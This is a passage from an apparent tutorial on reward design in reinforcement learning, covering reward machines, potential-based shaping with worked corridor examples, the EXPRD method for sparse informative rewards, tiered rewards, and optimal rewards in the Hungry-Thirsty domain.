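| 2 (has key) | Learner pushes the door | End | 10 |

All other moves give 0 and leave the stage unchanged. Ordinary Q-learning works here as long as the learner observes both its cell and the stage. With γ = 0.9, the best move in cell 4 is to go left if the learner doesn't have the key (value 5.905) and right if it does (value 9).

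Because the expert has written the stages explicitly, the learner can also use them to learn faster. In the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the learner updates its estimates for every stage after each move, not just for the stage it is in. If it pushes the door without the key, it gets nothing, but under the machine's rules the same push would have earned 10 in the second stage, so the learner can learn the value of the door before it finds the key. With Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy.

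Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each change of stage. It can learn quickly but may settle on a worse solution. For example, a robot fetching coffee for an office may go to the nearest coffee machine even when one further away would make the whole trip shorter.

The expert can also build prohibitions into a machine. In the coffee task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, breaking a decoration ends the run with no reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes machines with a rejecting stage for unrecoverable failures like this one and an accepting stage for success. These machines depend on detecting events correctly. If a faulty sensor wrongly indicates that the learner has taken the key, the machine moves to the second stage and starts rewarding useless pushes at the door.

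### Choosing between a weighted sum and stages

A weighted sum with n terms requires n measurements and n − 1 exchange rates between the terms. The expert can find the rates by answering questions. A reward machine requires a detector for every event and a rule for what each event does in each stage. A task with a fixed order needs about one stage per step, but if the order is free, the number of stages can grow very fast. Fetching coffee and mail in either order takes four stages before delivery (neither, coffee only, mail only, both), and ten errands in any order would take 1,024.

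A weighted sum suits aims that involve trade-offs, because the weights set how much of one outcome makes up for a loss in another. However, it gives the same score to any two runs with the same totals, even if events happened in a different order. An expert can get around this by defining a measurement such as "pushed the door while holding the key", but that requires keeping track of the key, which is what the stages in a reward machine are for.

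A reward machine can express sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. It has a fixed number of stages, so it cannot keep an unlimited count. With enough stages, it could reward every tenth delivery, but it could not give a reward equal to the total number of deliveries so far if that total had no upper limit.

An expert can also combine the two forms, since Toro Icarte and colleagues allow each stage to have its own reward function. A taxi's reward could penalize only the minutes and dollars spent on the way to a passenger, then also penalize hard braking once the passenger is inside. The expert would then have to set the weights separately for each stage.

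## Adding hints without changing what is optimal

Even a correct task reward can be so sparse that the learner takes far too long to find it, so experts add hints. In the five-cell corridor, a natural hint is a bonus of b every time the learner enters cell 3, the halfway point, on top of the reward of 10 for leaving.

From cell 3, walking straight out is still worth 8.1. But the learner could also step to cell 4 and back, over and over, collecting b on every second move. That policy has a return of

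0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b,

which exceeds 8.1 once b is above 1.71. A bonus of 2 looks modest next to a reward of 10, but it makes circling worth 9.47, and a learner that starts anywhere in cells 1 to 4 does best by never leaving. Only a learner that starts in cell 5 would still walk out.

The best-known real case is a program that learned to balance a simulated bicycle, described in Randløv's *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998). At each step, the program received the tilt of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast both were changing. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. Across 40 training runs, it fell an average of about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

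Getting the bicycle to a destination was harder. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded the program whenever it rode towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, because the program received reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

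### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to charge the learner for leaving a good state as well as paying it for arriving. The expert assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To turn the faulty bonus into a hint of this kind, the expert gives cell 3 a potential of b and every other cell a potential of 0. Entering cell 3 now adds 0.9b to the reward, and leaving it subtracts b. A learner that starts in cell 3 and circles forever loses b on its first move and gains 0.9b on its second, which is worth 0.81b after discounting. Each lap therefore loses 0.19b, and the discounted losses from all the laps add up to exactly b. A learner that walks out also loses b, once. Since the hint lowers both policies' returns by the same amount, walking out stays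 ahead by 8.1 however large b is.

The name comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the energy needed to move through some force fields depends only on where the journey starts and ends. Apart from discounting, the same is true of the total reward these hints add.

The proof is a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel. Suppose a run passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its hints, discounted as usual, add up to

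[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and γᴺΦ(s_N). If the run never stops, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to 0 as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run does stop, the expert can set the potential of its last state to 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the hints shift every policy's return by the same amount. In a random environment, the sum holds for each possible run and therefore for the average.

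Because every policy's value shifts by the same amount, the whole ranking of policies stays the same, not just the optimum. A policy that falls 0.3 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 0.3 short under the task reward, so Ng and colleagues could conclude that near-optimal policies under the shaped reward are also near-optimal for the task. If a learner can represent only some policies, the best of those is also the same under both rewards.

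The guarantee that hints don't change what is optimal depends on the γ in the formula. If the expert left it out and used plain differences, the learner would gain b on entering cell 3 and lose b on leaving. A learner that circles regains b each time it returns, so from cell 3 it loses only about 0.53b in total, while one that leaves for good loses b. Circling would win again for any b above 17.1, which is ten times the original threshold. The guarantee also fails if the expert computes the hints with one discount factor and the learner trains with another.

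### The potential where a run stops

The potential at the last state of a run needs care. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the original proof covers only tasks that go on forever or have a single end state. Without discounting, a non-zero potential at a single end state that every run reaches would add the same amount to every run, so it would not change what is optimal. With two end states, a non-zero potential can change which one the learner should aim for.

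*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a learner can finish in one state for a reward of 100 or in another for nothing. If the expert gives the good ending a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1,000, the shaped rewards for finishing are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, before subtracting the potential of the state the learner comes from. The worthless ending has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost everyone uses a higher γ.

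Grześ had earlier proposed giving no hint on the final move. This fails because the same unequal potentials could be assigned to the states just before the two endings. He later solved the problem by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops. This works because, when the hints telescope, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) is the only part that depends on what the learner did, and a zero potential removes it.

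The rule also covers runs that a time limit cuts short, where any state can be the last one. That state's potential needs to be zero only when the run ends there, not when the learner passes through it in other runs. As a result, a correct final move can get a negative hint. If Φ = V* in the corridor and time runs out just as the learner correctly steps from cell 3 to cell 4, the hint is 0 − 8.1 = −8.1, which takes back the potential the learner had built up.

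### Are other hints safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any hint that cannot be written as a difference in potentials makes a bad policy optimal for some environment and task reward. So if an expert knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, only hints that are differences in potentials are sure to be safe.

Most experts know more than that. A designer may be unsure where the walls of a maze are, for example, but certain that nobody can jump from one end to the other. Jenner and colleagues considered hints that must be safe for every task reward and in every environment consistent with a list of moves that might be possible. They showed that potential-based hints are still the only safe ones, provided that whenever the learner might go from one state to either of two others, the list allows different actions to lead to them. The result also assumes that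 γ is below 1 and that rewards are bounded. They model the end of a task as a state that the learner stays in forever.

The converse guarantees only that a hint not derived from potentials will change the optimal policy in some tasks. No set of potentials produces the earlier hint of +1 for each move right and −1 for each move left, yet it does no harm in the corridor, because "always go right" was already optimal. It would do harm if the exit gave no reward and each move left in cell 1 gave 0.5. The best policy would then be to stay in cell 1, but the hint would lead the learner to leave.

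An expert who knows both the environment and the task reward can also use hints that are not potential-based. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. Potential-based hints need no checking, but someone has to check the others against the particular task.

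### Good and bad potentials in the corridor

Any potentials leave the optimal behavior unchanged as long as endings are handled correctly, so the expert can choose them purely to speed up learning. The ideal choice is the optimal value function, V*. With Φ = V*, the total reward for each move is minus the value it loses relative to the best move, so a move left from cell 3 gets 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.539. The opposite choice, Φ = −V*, is about as misleading as a potential can be. The table gives the total reward for each move, including the 10 at the exit.

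| Cell | Φ = V*: right | Φ = V*: left | Φ = −V*: right | Φ = −V*: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.385 | 0 | 1.385 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.539 | 0 | 1.539 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.9 | 20 | 1.9 |

With Φ = V*, the learner only has to compare the immediate rewards of its two actions. A Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero, and which always takes the action with the higher estimate, would try left at most once in each cell. It would leave the corridor within 14 moves on its first run. Without hints, it would take 30 moves on average and still have most of its learning left to do.

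With Φ = −V*, a learner that looks one step ahead goes left in every cell except the last, but going right is still optimal. A learner in cell 1 that keeps pressing left collects 0.6561 per move, for a return of 0.6561 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.561. If it walks out, it gets nothing for four moves and then 20, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 20 = 13.122. The difference is 6.561, the same as before the expert added hints.

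The learner has to find the exit to discover this. If it took the move with the higher immediate reward 95% of the time and the other move 5% of the time, it would need about 160,000 moves on average to leave from cell 1. A Q-learner would probably not be misled for that long. Until it reaches the exit, every endless path from a given cell has the same total of hints, so its estimates for left and right gradually approach each other. But it gets no help in the meantime, and a learner that never explored would keep choosing left forever.

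A wrong potential therefore slows learning but doesn't change the optimal policy, which the learner can still find if it explores enough. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited.

Crude potentials can also be useful. Suppose the expert knows only that the exit is somewhere to the right and uses the cell numbers 1 to 5 as potentials. From cell 3, moving right adds 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 to the reward, and moving left adds 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. Every move right increases the reward and every move left reduces it, even though the potentials are far from the true values.

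Ng and colleagues tested rough potentials on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They reasoned that a learner heading for the goal would make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. From ten squares away, that gives −12.5. They also tried half that potential, which is a poor estimate of the true values. Both sped up learning, and the full one helped more.

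In another of their tests, the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. They used the potential −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. This is the safe version of the halfway bonus in the corridor, because the state records which flags the learner has, so the learner cannot earn the same increase twice without first losing it.

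Plain bonuses for subgoals have no such guarantee. Devidze and colleagues point out that these bonuses often change which policy is optimal, even when the expert has picked sensible subgoals.

### Hints as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) offers another explanation of why a bad potential does no lasting damage. It compares two Q-learners. One receives potential-based hints. The other receives none, but the expert adds Φ(s) to its starting estimate for every action in state s. The paper proves that if both learners have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount after every move.

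In cell 3, with Φ = V* and each update covering half the distance to its target, the learner with hints starts with an estimate of 0 for moving left. After one such move, the hint of −1.539 lowers this to −0.77. The learner without hints starts at 8.1, and its target is 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561, so its estimate also drops by 0.77, to 7.33. The first learner's estimates stay below the second's by the potential of the state. This gap is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect which has the higher estimate.

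The two learners also behave alike if each chooses actions using only the differences between its own estimates. Nearly all common rules do this, including taking the action with the highest estimate, taking it most of the time and otherwise acting at random, and the "softmax" rule, which makes an action more likely the higher its estimate. A rule that depended on the absolute size of an estimate, such as "explore until some action looks worth more than 5", would break the equivalence.

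Q-learning converges to the optimal values from any starting estimates, given enough exploration and suitably shrinking updates. A potential-based hint has the same effect as changing those starting estimates, so under these conditions even a bad hint can't ruin the final result. When the learner keeps a table of estimates, the expert can therefore leave the reward alone and put the hint in the table's starting values. Sutton and Barto also recommend using the initial value function to supply prior knowledge.

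Wiewiora also uses the equivalence to warn that when starting estimates are below the true values, the number of moves a learner needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the environment. In an environment without randomness, estimates that start too high avoid this, because each action the learner tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to others. Grześ reports that researchers have argued, for the same reason, for potentials at least as high as V* when the learner explores by assuming that unfamiliar states are good. An expert who is unsure of the values should therefore lean towards overestimating them.

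The shortcut is less useful for learners that don't keep a table, because a neural network's starting estimates are hard to set state by state, whereas adding a number to the reward is easy. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still have an added benefit where states are continuous or the learner's representation of them is limited.

### How much time hints can save

Invariance does not determine how fast an agent learns. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) set out to prove how much an expert's rough knowledge can speed up learning. They assume that an expert estimates each state's optimal value and that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. A β close to 1 means a tight estimate.

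Their method modifies an existing algorithm, UCBVI, rather than adding differences in potential to the reward. UCBVI gives the learner a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried. Their method scales this bonus by the expert's estimate, so the learner spends less effort on states that the expert considers poor. It also caps the learner's own estimate of each state at β times the expert's.

The cap lets the learner rule out whole regions. To apply this to the corridor, suppose the expert's estimates equal V* and β is 1.2. Moving left from cell 3 is then worth at most 0.9 × 1.2 × 7.29 = 7.87, while moving right is worth 8.1, so the learner soon stops going left. If β is 1.5, the limit rises to 9.84, which is above 8.1, so the cap no longer rules out moving left.

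Gupta and colleagues measure regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with playing optimally from the start. For plain UCBVI, the bound on regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of states and the number of runs. With the expert's estimates, only the states that the estimates can't rule out count toward that term. The other states add a term that grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of runs.

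The experiments used small mazes. In one, the learner started in the middle of a double corridor, with the goal on the left and many useless states on the right. The expert's estimates saved a lot of time there by letting the learner abandon the right-hand side. The gains were much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Across the mazes, using both changes worked best, and the cap usually helped more than scaling the bonus.

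Poor estimates did little harm in an open grid unless they were very poor. They slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal and a mistake along one is hard to get around. A version that tried several values of β while learning did about as well as one with β set in advance, except when the estimates were bad.

These results support the idea that hints help most when they let the learner skip large parts of the environment. They are weaker evidence about how much a human expert's hints would help. The researchers made the estimates by multiplying each true optimal value by a random factor, but a person's errors are more likely to be systematic, such as ignoring a wall. The mazes were also small enough for the learner to keep a table of every state.

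### Where the guarantee stops

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it doesn't ensure that the learner has reached a good one by the time training stops. If training stops before a learner with Φ = −V* finds the exit, it has learned to go left, and its task return is 0. This matters for most large projects, which stop training when the budget runs out, without proof that the policy is optimal.

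Writing useful hints also requires some knowledge of the task. The cell numbers worked as potentials in the corridor because the way to the exit was direct. If the exit is locked and the key is in cell 2, the same potentials give a learner without the key 0.5 for moving right from cell 4 and −1.3 for moving left towards the key. The expert could fix this by giving higher potentials to states in which the learner has the key, but only after recognizing that the key matters.

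Later work has tried to reduce this burden. Researchers have extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training and to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the learner's current estimate of the value function as a changing potential, so nobody has to write one. The 2024 work on intrinsic motivation applies potential-based shaping to the bonuses that agents give themselves for exploring. In both cases, the hints come from the learner rather than from an expert.

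Gupta and colleagues observe that potential-based shaping is rarely used in practice, and that most applications rely on carefully tuned rewards that may change the optimal policy. When an expert does use potential-based shaping, a good potential tends to make the reward hard to read. For example, the corridor's task reward is non-zero in only one cell, but with Φ = V* every cell has a non-zero reward for at least one action.

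## Choosing a few states to reward

Full shaping, meaning potential-based shaping with Φ = V*, produces a reward function that gets harder to read as the environment grows. Devidze and colleagues tested their methods on a 49-cell grid where the task reward is non-zero in one cell. Full shaping makes the reward non-zero in all 49. With four actions per cell, a person checking the shaped reward has to read 196 numbers.

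They give three reasons why an expert might want fewer rewarded states. First, the learner may be a person. A student can understand a bonus for picking up a key, but a table of numbers like −1.539 would be little help. Second, an engineer who is debugging can check a handful of rewards by hand. Third, tampering is easier to notice. If only six cells should carry a reward, one that an attacker adds to a seventh stands out, whereas a small change to one of 196 decimals is hard to spot.

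The EXPRD method lets the expert set a budget of B extra states that may carry a reward, on top of the goal states. It then searches for the most informative reward within that budget that still leads to optimal behaviour.

### Measuring how late a mistake shows up

EXPRD compares reward functions by scoring how informative they are. The score is based on the h-step value of an action, which is the expected discounted sum of the rewards at steps 0 to h when the learner takes that action and then follows an optimal policy. The h-step gap of a wrong action is the h-step value of the right action minus that of the wrong one. It measures how much worse the wrong action looks from the first h + 1 rewards alone.

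Under the corridor's task reward, an agent that walks straight out from cell 3 collects the 10 on its third move, at step 2. If it first makes one move left, it collects the 10 at step 4.

| h | Right first | Left first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 4 or more | 8.1 | 6.561 | 1.539 |

For the first two steps, the mistake doesn't show in the rewards. The gap is then far larger than its true size because the slower path hasn't reached the exit yet, and it settles at its true size only from h = 4. In a corridor of fifty cells, a learner in cell 1 would have to count fifty rewards before it saw any difference between left and right. Under full shaping with V*, the gap is 1.539 at every horizon, including h = 0.

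EXPRD scores a reward by how far its gaps fall short of the true ones. With δ*(s, a) for the true loss from wrong action a in state s, and δₕ(s, a) for its h-step gap under the designed reward, each combination of state, wrong action and horizon contributes

−max(0, δ*(s, a) − δₕ(s, a)).

This is a negated hinge loss. It is 0 when the gap is large enough and falls steadily as the gap shrinks, so the inflated 8.1 adds nothing extra and can't make up for a missing gap elsewhere. The informativeness of a reward is the sum of these terms over a list of horizons that the expert chooses. Its maximum is 0, which full shaping reaches.

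The score does not depend on what a particular learner already does well. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) later introduced a score that adapts to the learner's progress.

### What the designed reward must preserve

The expert gives EXPRD the environment, the task reward, the optimal values under that reward, and one or more optimal policies as targets. Under the designed reward, following a target policy must be better than every wrong action in every state by at least a set margin. The margin for each state is the smallest loss that a wrong action causes there under the task reward.

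This guarantees invariance, but some of the task's optimal policies may stop being optimal. If two routes to the goal are equally short, the designed reward may make only one of them optimal, whereas potential-based shaping would keep both optimal.

The margin makes the rule stricter than invariance alone requires. Suppose the expert wants to add a bonus of x for moving right in cell 3 and no reward can exceed 10. The bonus also adds 0.9x to the value of stepping back from cell 4 to collect it. The gap in cell 4 was exactly the required 1.71, so EXPRD rejects any positive x, even one too small to make circling worthwhile.

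A penalty for moving left in cell 3 has no such side effect. With the horizons used in the experiments, h = 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the corridor's task reward loses points only at h = 1, in the three cells more than two moves from the exit. Its score is −(1.539 + 1.385 + 0.656) = −3.58. A penalty of 1.539 for moving left in cell 3 raises the score to −2.04, the highest possible with one extra cell.

A perfect score is possible when two cells carry a reward in addition to the exit, making three of the five cells. One solution gives +0.73 for moving right in cell 2, −0.7 for moving left there, and −2.2 for moving left in cell 3. Because of the penalty in cell 3, the agent no longer gains by going back to collect the bonus in cell 2.

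That perfect score depends on leaving h = 0 off the list of horizons. At h = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so a perfect score would need a reward in every cell where the learner can make a mistake. The expert's choice of horizons therefore partly determines how sparse a good reward can be.

### Finding the states

EXPRD splits the search into two parts. One part finds the best reward values for a fixed set of states. Standard solvers can do this efficiently because the invariance constraints are linear in those values and the score is concave, which means any local maximum is also a global maximum. A solution always exists because the task reward itself satisfies the constraints.

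Choosing the states is harder, because the 49-cell grid has about 1.7 million ways to choose five cells besides the goal. EXPRD adds states greedily, one at a time. It tries each remaining state, solves for the best reward values each time, and keeps the state that raises the score most, repeating this until it reaches the allowed number of states. Choosing five cells this way requires solving for the reward values 230 times.

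An expert who has a view on which states matter can add a bonus, weighted by λ, for choosing those states. At λ = 0 the expert's view has no effect. As λ grows without limit, the algorithm uses exactly the states the expert ranks highest and computes only their reward values.

A greedy choice can miss the best combination. Devidze and colleagues prove a bound for a version of the score with a penalty on large rewards. Counting improvement from the best reward that uses goal states alone, they show that

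greedy improvement ≥ (1 − e⁻ᶜ) × best possible improvement.

The constant c is below 1, so the guarantee is always below 63%, and with c = 0.1 it is under 10%. The proof requires several conditions, and c depends on how comfortably they hold:

- The score must curve downward at least at some minimum rate, and its slope must not change faster than some maximum rate.
- At the best reward for any chosen set, the slope along the chosen states must not be too steep.
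- Every state not yet chosen must still offer a minimum slope.
- There must be room to change the reward in an unchosen state without breaking the constraints.

The negated hinge loss, the score used in the experiments, does not meet the first condition because its slope changes abruptly at the point where a gap becomes large enough. The theorem is therefore only a rough argument that greedy choice is reasonable for this score.

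The computation also grows quickly. In the appendix to the thesis, Devidze reports that a laptop took about 6 to 102 seconds to solve a single inner problem for a chain of 175 states, depending on the number of actions. Choosing five states in that chain requires solving 860 such problems, which would take the laptop from about an hour and a half to a full day if it solved them one after another.

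### Four rooms

The 49-cell grid is a seven-by-seven square divided into four rooms, which are joined by gaps in the walls, or gates. To earn a reward of 10, the learner must reach the top right corner and then move right. Each move has a 10% chance of being replaced by a different action, and γ is 0.95. Each run lasts at most 50 moves. The learner used Q-learning on the designed reward. The researchers measured its performance by the task reward and averaged the results over 40 repetitions.

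For comparison, they also wrote a reward by hand. They ranked the goal first, then the gates, then the centres of the rooms, and took the top five cells. In each of these cells, one optimal action earned +1 and every other action earned −1. The table gives Devidze's figures for how many runs the learner needed to reach 25%, 75% and 95% of the full expected reward.

| Reward | Cells with a reward | Score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
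|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-picked subgoals | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| EXPRD, same subgoals | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, B = 3 | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, B = 5 | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| EXPRD, all cells | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaping with V* | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Shaping from the hand-picked reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |

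The hand-picked reward failed for the same reason as the halfway bonus in the corridor. A learner can step through a gate for +1, step back, and step through again. If it never slips, the discounted return from repeating this is 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3, more than the 10 at the goal. In the worst cell, taking an action that is optimal under the hand-picked reward loses 4.84 of the task's value.

EXPRD repaired this reward by recalculating the rewards for the same five subgoal cells under the invariance constraints. The learner then reached 95%, but it needed 14,252 runs, only about 30% fewer than with the task reward. When EXPRD also chose the five cells, the learner needed 822 runs.

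Most of the benefit at the 95% mark therefore came from choosing better cells. EXPRD's best three cells scored higher than the expert's five, even though the expert's choice of gates looks sensible and EXPRD's picks also included gates. Adding cells can never lower the best score, so at least one of EXPRD's three must have been a cell that the expert left out.

Rewarding five extra cells kept the reward readable, but the learner needed 55 times as many runs as with full shaping. It still needed only about a twenty-fifth as many as with the task reward alone.

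In the last row, the designer worked out the optimal values under the faulty hand-picked reward and used them as potentials. Shaping with potentials never changes the optimal policy, so the fault disappeared, and the learner reached 95% after 146 runs. This method doesn't require solving the original task, but its reward is as dense as in full shaping.

The score predicts learning speed only roughly. The five-cell EXPRD reward scored higher than shaping from the hand-picked reward but took more than five times as many runs to reach 95%. Full shaping and EXPRD with all cells both scored 0, yet one took 15 runs and the other 90. These tests also used a version of the score that, unlike the general one, counts only the wrong action with the largest gap for each state and horizon. The proof that the inner problem is concave doesn't cover this version. Devidze tried five other formulas and two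 other lists of horizons, and EXPRD's rewards remained effective.

### The line with a key

The second test was the line with the key. Position on the line is continuous, so EXPRD has no list of states to search. The researchers therefore used state abstraction, which treats groups of similar states as one. They divided the line into 20 segments and counted each segment twice, with and without the key, which made 40 abstract states. Every position within an abstract state received the same reward.

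With a budget of five abstract states, EXPRD placed a large reward on picking up the key where it is available, which a person would probably have tried first. Q-learning learned the task with three of the designed rewards: this one, full shaping, and EXPRD's reward with all 40 states allowed.

Devidze also proves a limit on how much task value the abstraction can cost. The loss is at most

2ε_R / (1 − γ)² + γ · ε_T · R_max / (2(1 − γ)³).

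Here ε_R is the largest difference in task reward between positions in the same group, ε_T is the largest difference in where an action leads from those positions, and R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 10, the second term is 38,000 times ε_T. No policy can earn more than 10 in this task, so the limit is useful only if ε_T is tiny. A step covers about 0.075 of the line and a segment covers 0.05, so learners at opposite ends of a segment usually land in different segments, which makes ε_T too large for the limit to be useful.

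The case for abstraction therefore depends on the experiments. The learner did about as well when it divided the line into segments half as long. The designed rewards also helped a small neural network that took the exact position as input, though slightly less. Devidze warns that invariance may not hold for such a learner.

### Simple rules that cover every state

Counting rewarded states is a crude way to measure readability. A penalty of −1 for every step is non-zero everywhere, which makes it as dense as possible by this count, but one sentence describes it completely. Two related projects suggest that agents can also learn quickly from rules of this kind.

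Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, start from a target policy and look for the reward that teaches it fastest. They want a large action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. They also want a low "subjective discount", which is the smallest discount factor at which the target policy remains optimal. When it is low, the learner doesn't need to look far ahead to find the target policy. EXPRD has a similar aim of making mistakes visible at short horizons.

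Their method solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It keeps all rewards between −1 and 1 and makes the target action better than any other by the widest possible margin, at both the real discount factor and a smaller one. It needs the transition probabilities, as EXPRD does, but unlike EXPRD it doesn't limit how many states carry a reward.

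On a chain of 60 states, a +1 at the goal gave an action gap of only 0.0024, while a −1 for every step gave 0.0485. The program chose a combination of the two, and learning was faster with either the penalty or the combination than with the goal reward alone. Under a step penalty, starting estimates of zero are too high, so the learner keeps trying new actions.

The next experiment added subgoals every three states. The obvious design gave all 19 subgoals the same reward, −0.7, slightly higher than the usual −1. The agent learned more slowly with this design than with the combination that had no subgoals. It learned much faster with the program's version, in which the rewards rose towards the goal. A reward with a separate number for each state also worked well when the program designed it, but another dense reward, with an action gap near zero, did much worse. Rewarding more states therefore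 does not by itself fix the slow learning that sparse rewards cause.

The same three researchers and a colleague later removed the need for transition probabilities in *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022). They argue that the knowledge EXPRD requires is often unavailable, and that their group's own linear program is impractical for the same reason. With their method, the designer only sorts states into tiers, from worst to best, and gives every state in a tier the same reward.

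The rewards must be far enough apart. With three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), where reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the run, the condition is

r_obstacle < r_ordinary / (1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return from wandering among ordinary states forever. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer gives −1 for falling into lava, −0.9 for each ordinary step and 0 for the goal. These rewards are in the right order, but wandering forever returns −9 and falling into lava returns only −1, so a learner far from the goal may prefer the lava. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of correctly ordered rewards for a small grid with lava, and 90.5% of them led to a policy that was clearly worse than some alternative.

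One policy is "clearly worse" than another, or dominated by it, if by every point in time it is no more likely to have reached a goal and at least as likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly worse on at least one of the two. The researchers prove that a reward meeting the condition never produces a dominated policy, whatever the transition probabilities are. This guarantee is weaker than EXPRD's. If one route is 5% more likely to reach the goal and 8% more likely to end in lava, neither dominates, and the designer cannot control which one the learner takes.

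With more tiers, all rewards are zero or negative, and each tier's penalty must be more than 1 / (1 − γ) times the next higher tier's. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the expert could set the exit to 0, cells 4 and 5 to −0.1, cells 2 and 3 to −1.1, and cell 1 to −11.1. The learner then gets a higher return by reaching a higher tier quickly and not slipping back.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the four-flag grid from Ng, Harada and Russell's work on shaping, with one tier for each number of flags collected, from zero to four, and a sixth for the goal. Q-learning was faster with tiers than with a step penalty. When they used the tier values as potentials instead, learning was far slower than with the step penalty alone. Because the potentials were negative, the learner received extra reward for staying where it was. In the corridor's bottom tier, for example, each move that stays within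 the tier would add 0.9 × (−11.1) + 11.1 = 1.11, more than a step penalty of 1 subtracts. Such shaping does not change the optimal policy, but it removes the incentive to explore. Setting the learner's starting estimates very high restored that incentive, but learning was still faster with tiers.

Tiers also helped neural networks that learned from images in three small navigation tasks. But the penalties grow tenfold per tier at γ = 0.9 and a hundredfold at γ = 0.99, and neural networks need rewards in a narrow range. Squeezing the rewards into the range from −1 to 0 made the upper tiers almost indistinguishable. In a task with four rooms, using more than five tiers slowed learning.

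Neither project compared its rewards with EXPRD's, so it is unclear which approach leads to the fastest learning for a given amount of expert knowledge. All three used small navigation tasks, where a designer can easily see where the gates, keys and subgoals are. It is also unknown whether people find a six-cell reward easier to follow than a step penalty or a set of tiers. Devidze tested only simulated learners and left studies with people, such as trainees on surgical simulators, to future work.

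## Fitting the reward to a particular learner

EXPRD and similar methods produce the same reward for every learner. But the best reward can depend on how far the learner plans ahead, what it has learned so far, and what rewards it already gets from other sources.

### A penalty for thirst

Singh and colleagues treated the choice of reward as a search. The designer fixes a learner, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the learner's whole life. For each candidate r, the designer starts the learner from scratch in a randomly chosen environment, lets it train on r, and scores the resulting history h. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average score:

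r* = arg max E[F(h) | r].

The score counts everything that happens during learning, so a reward that quickly leads to good behaviour can score higher than one that leads to perfect behaviour too late. The definition does not require invariance.

They tested this in the Hungry-Thirsty domain, a six-by-six grid that walls divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these locations change only between lives. Eating stops the learner's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty learner can't eat, and after a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step.

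Sutton and Barto would advise rewarding only eating. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, in agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The best one was as follows.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
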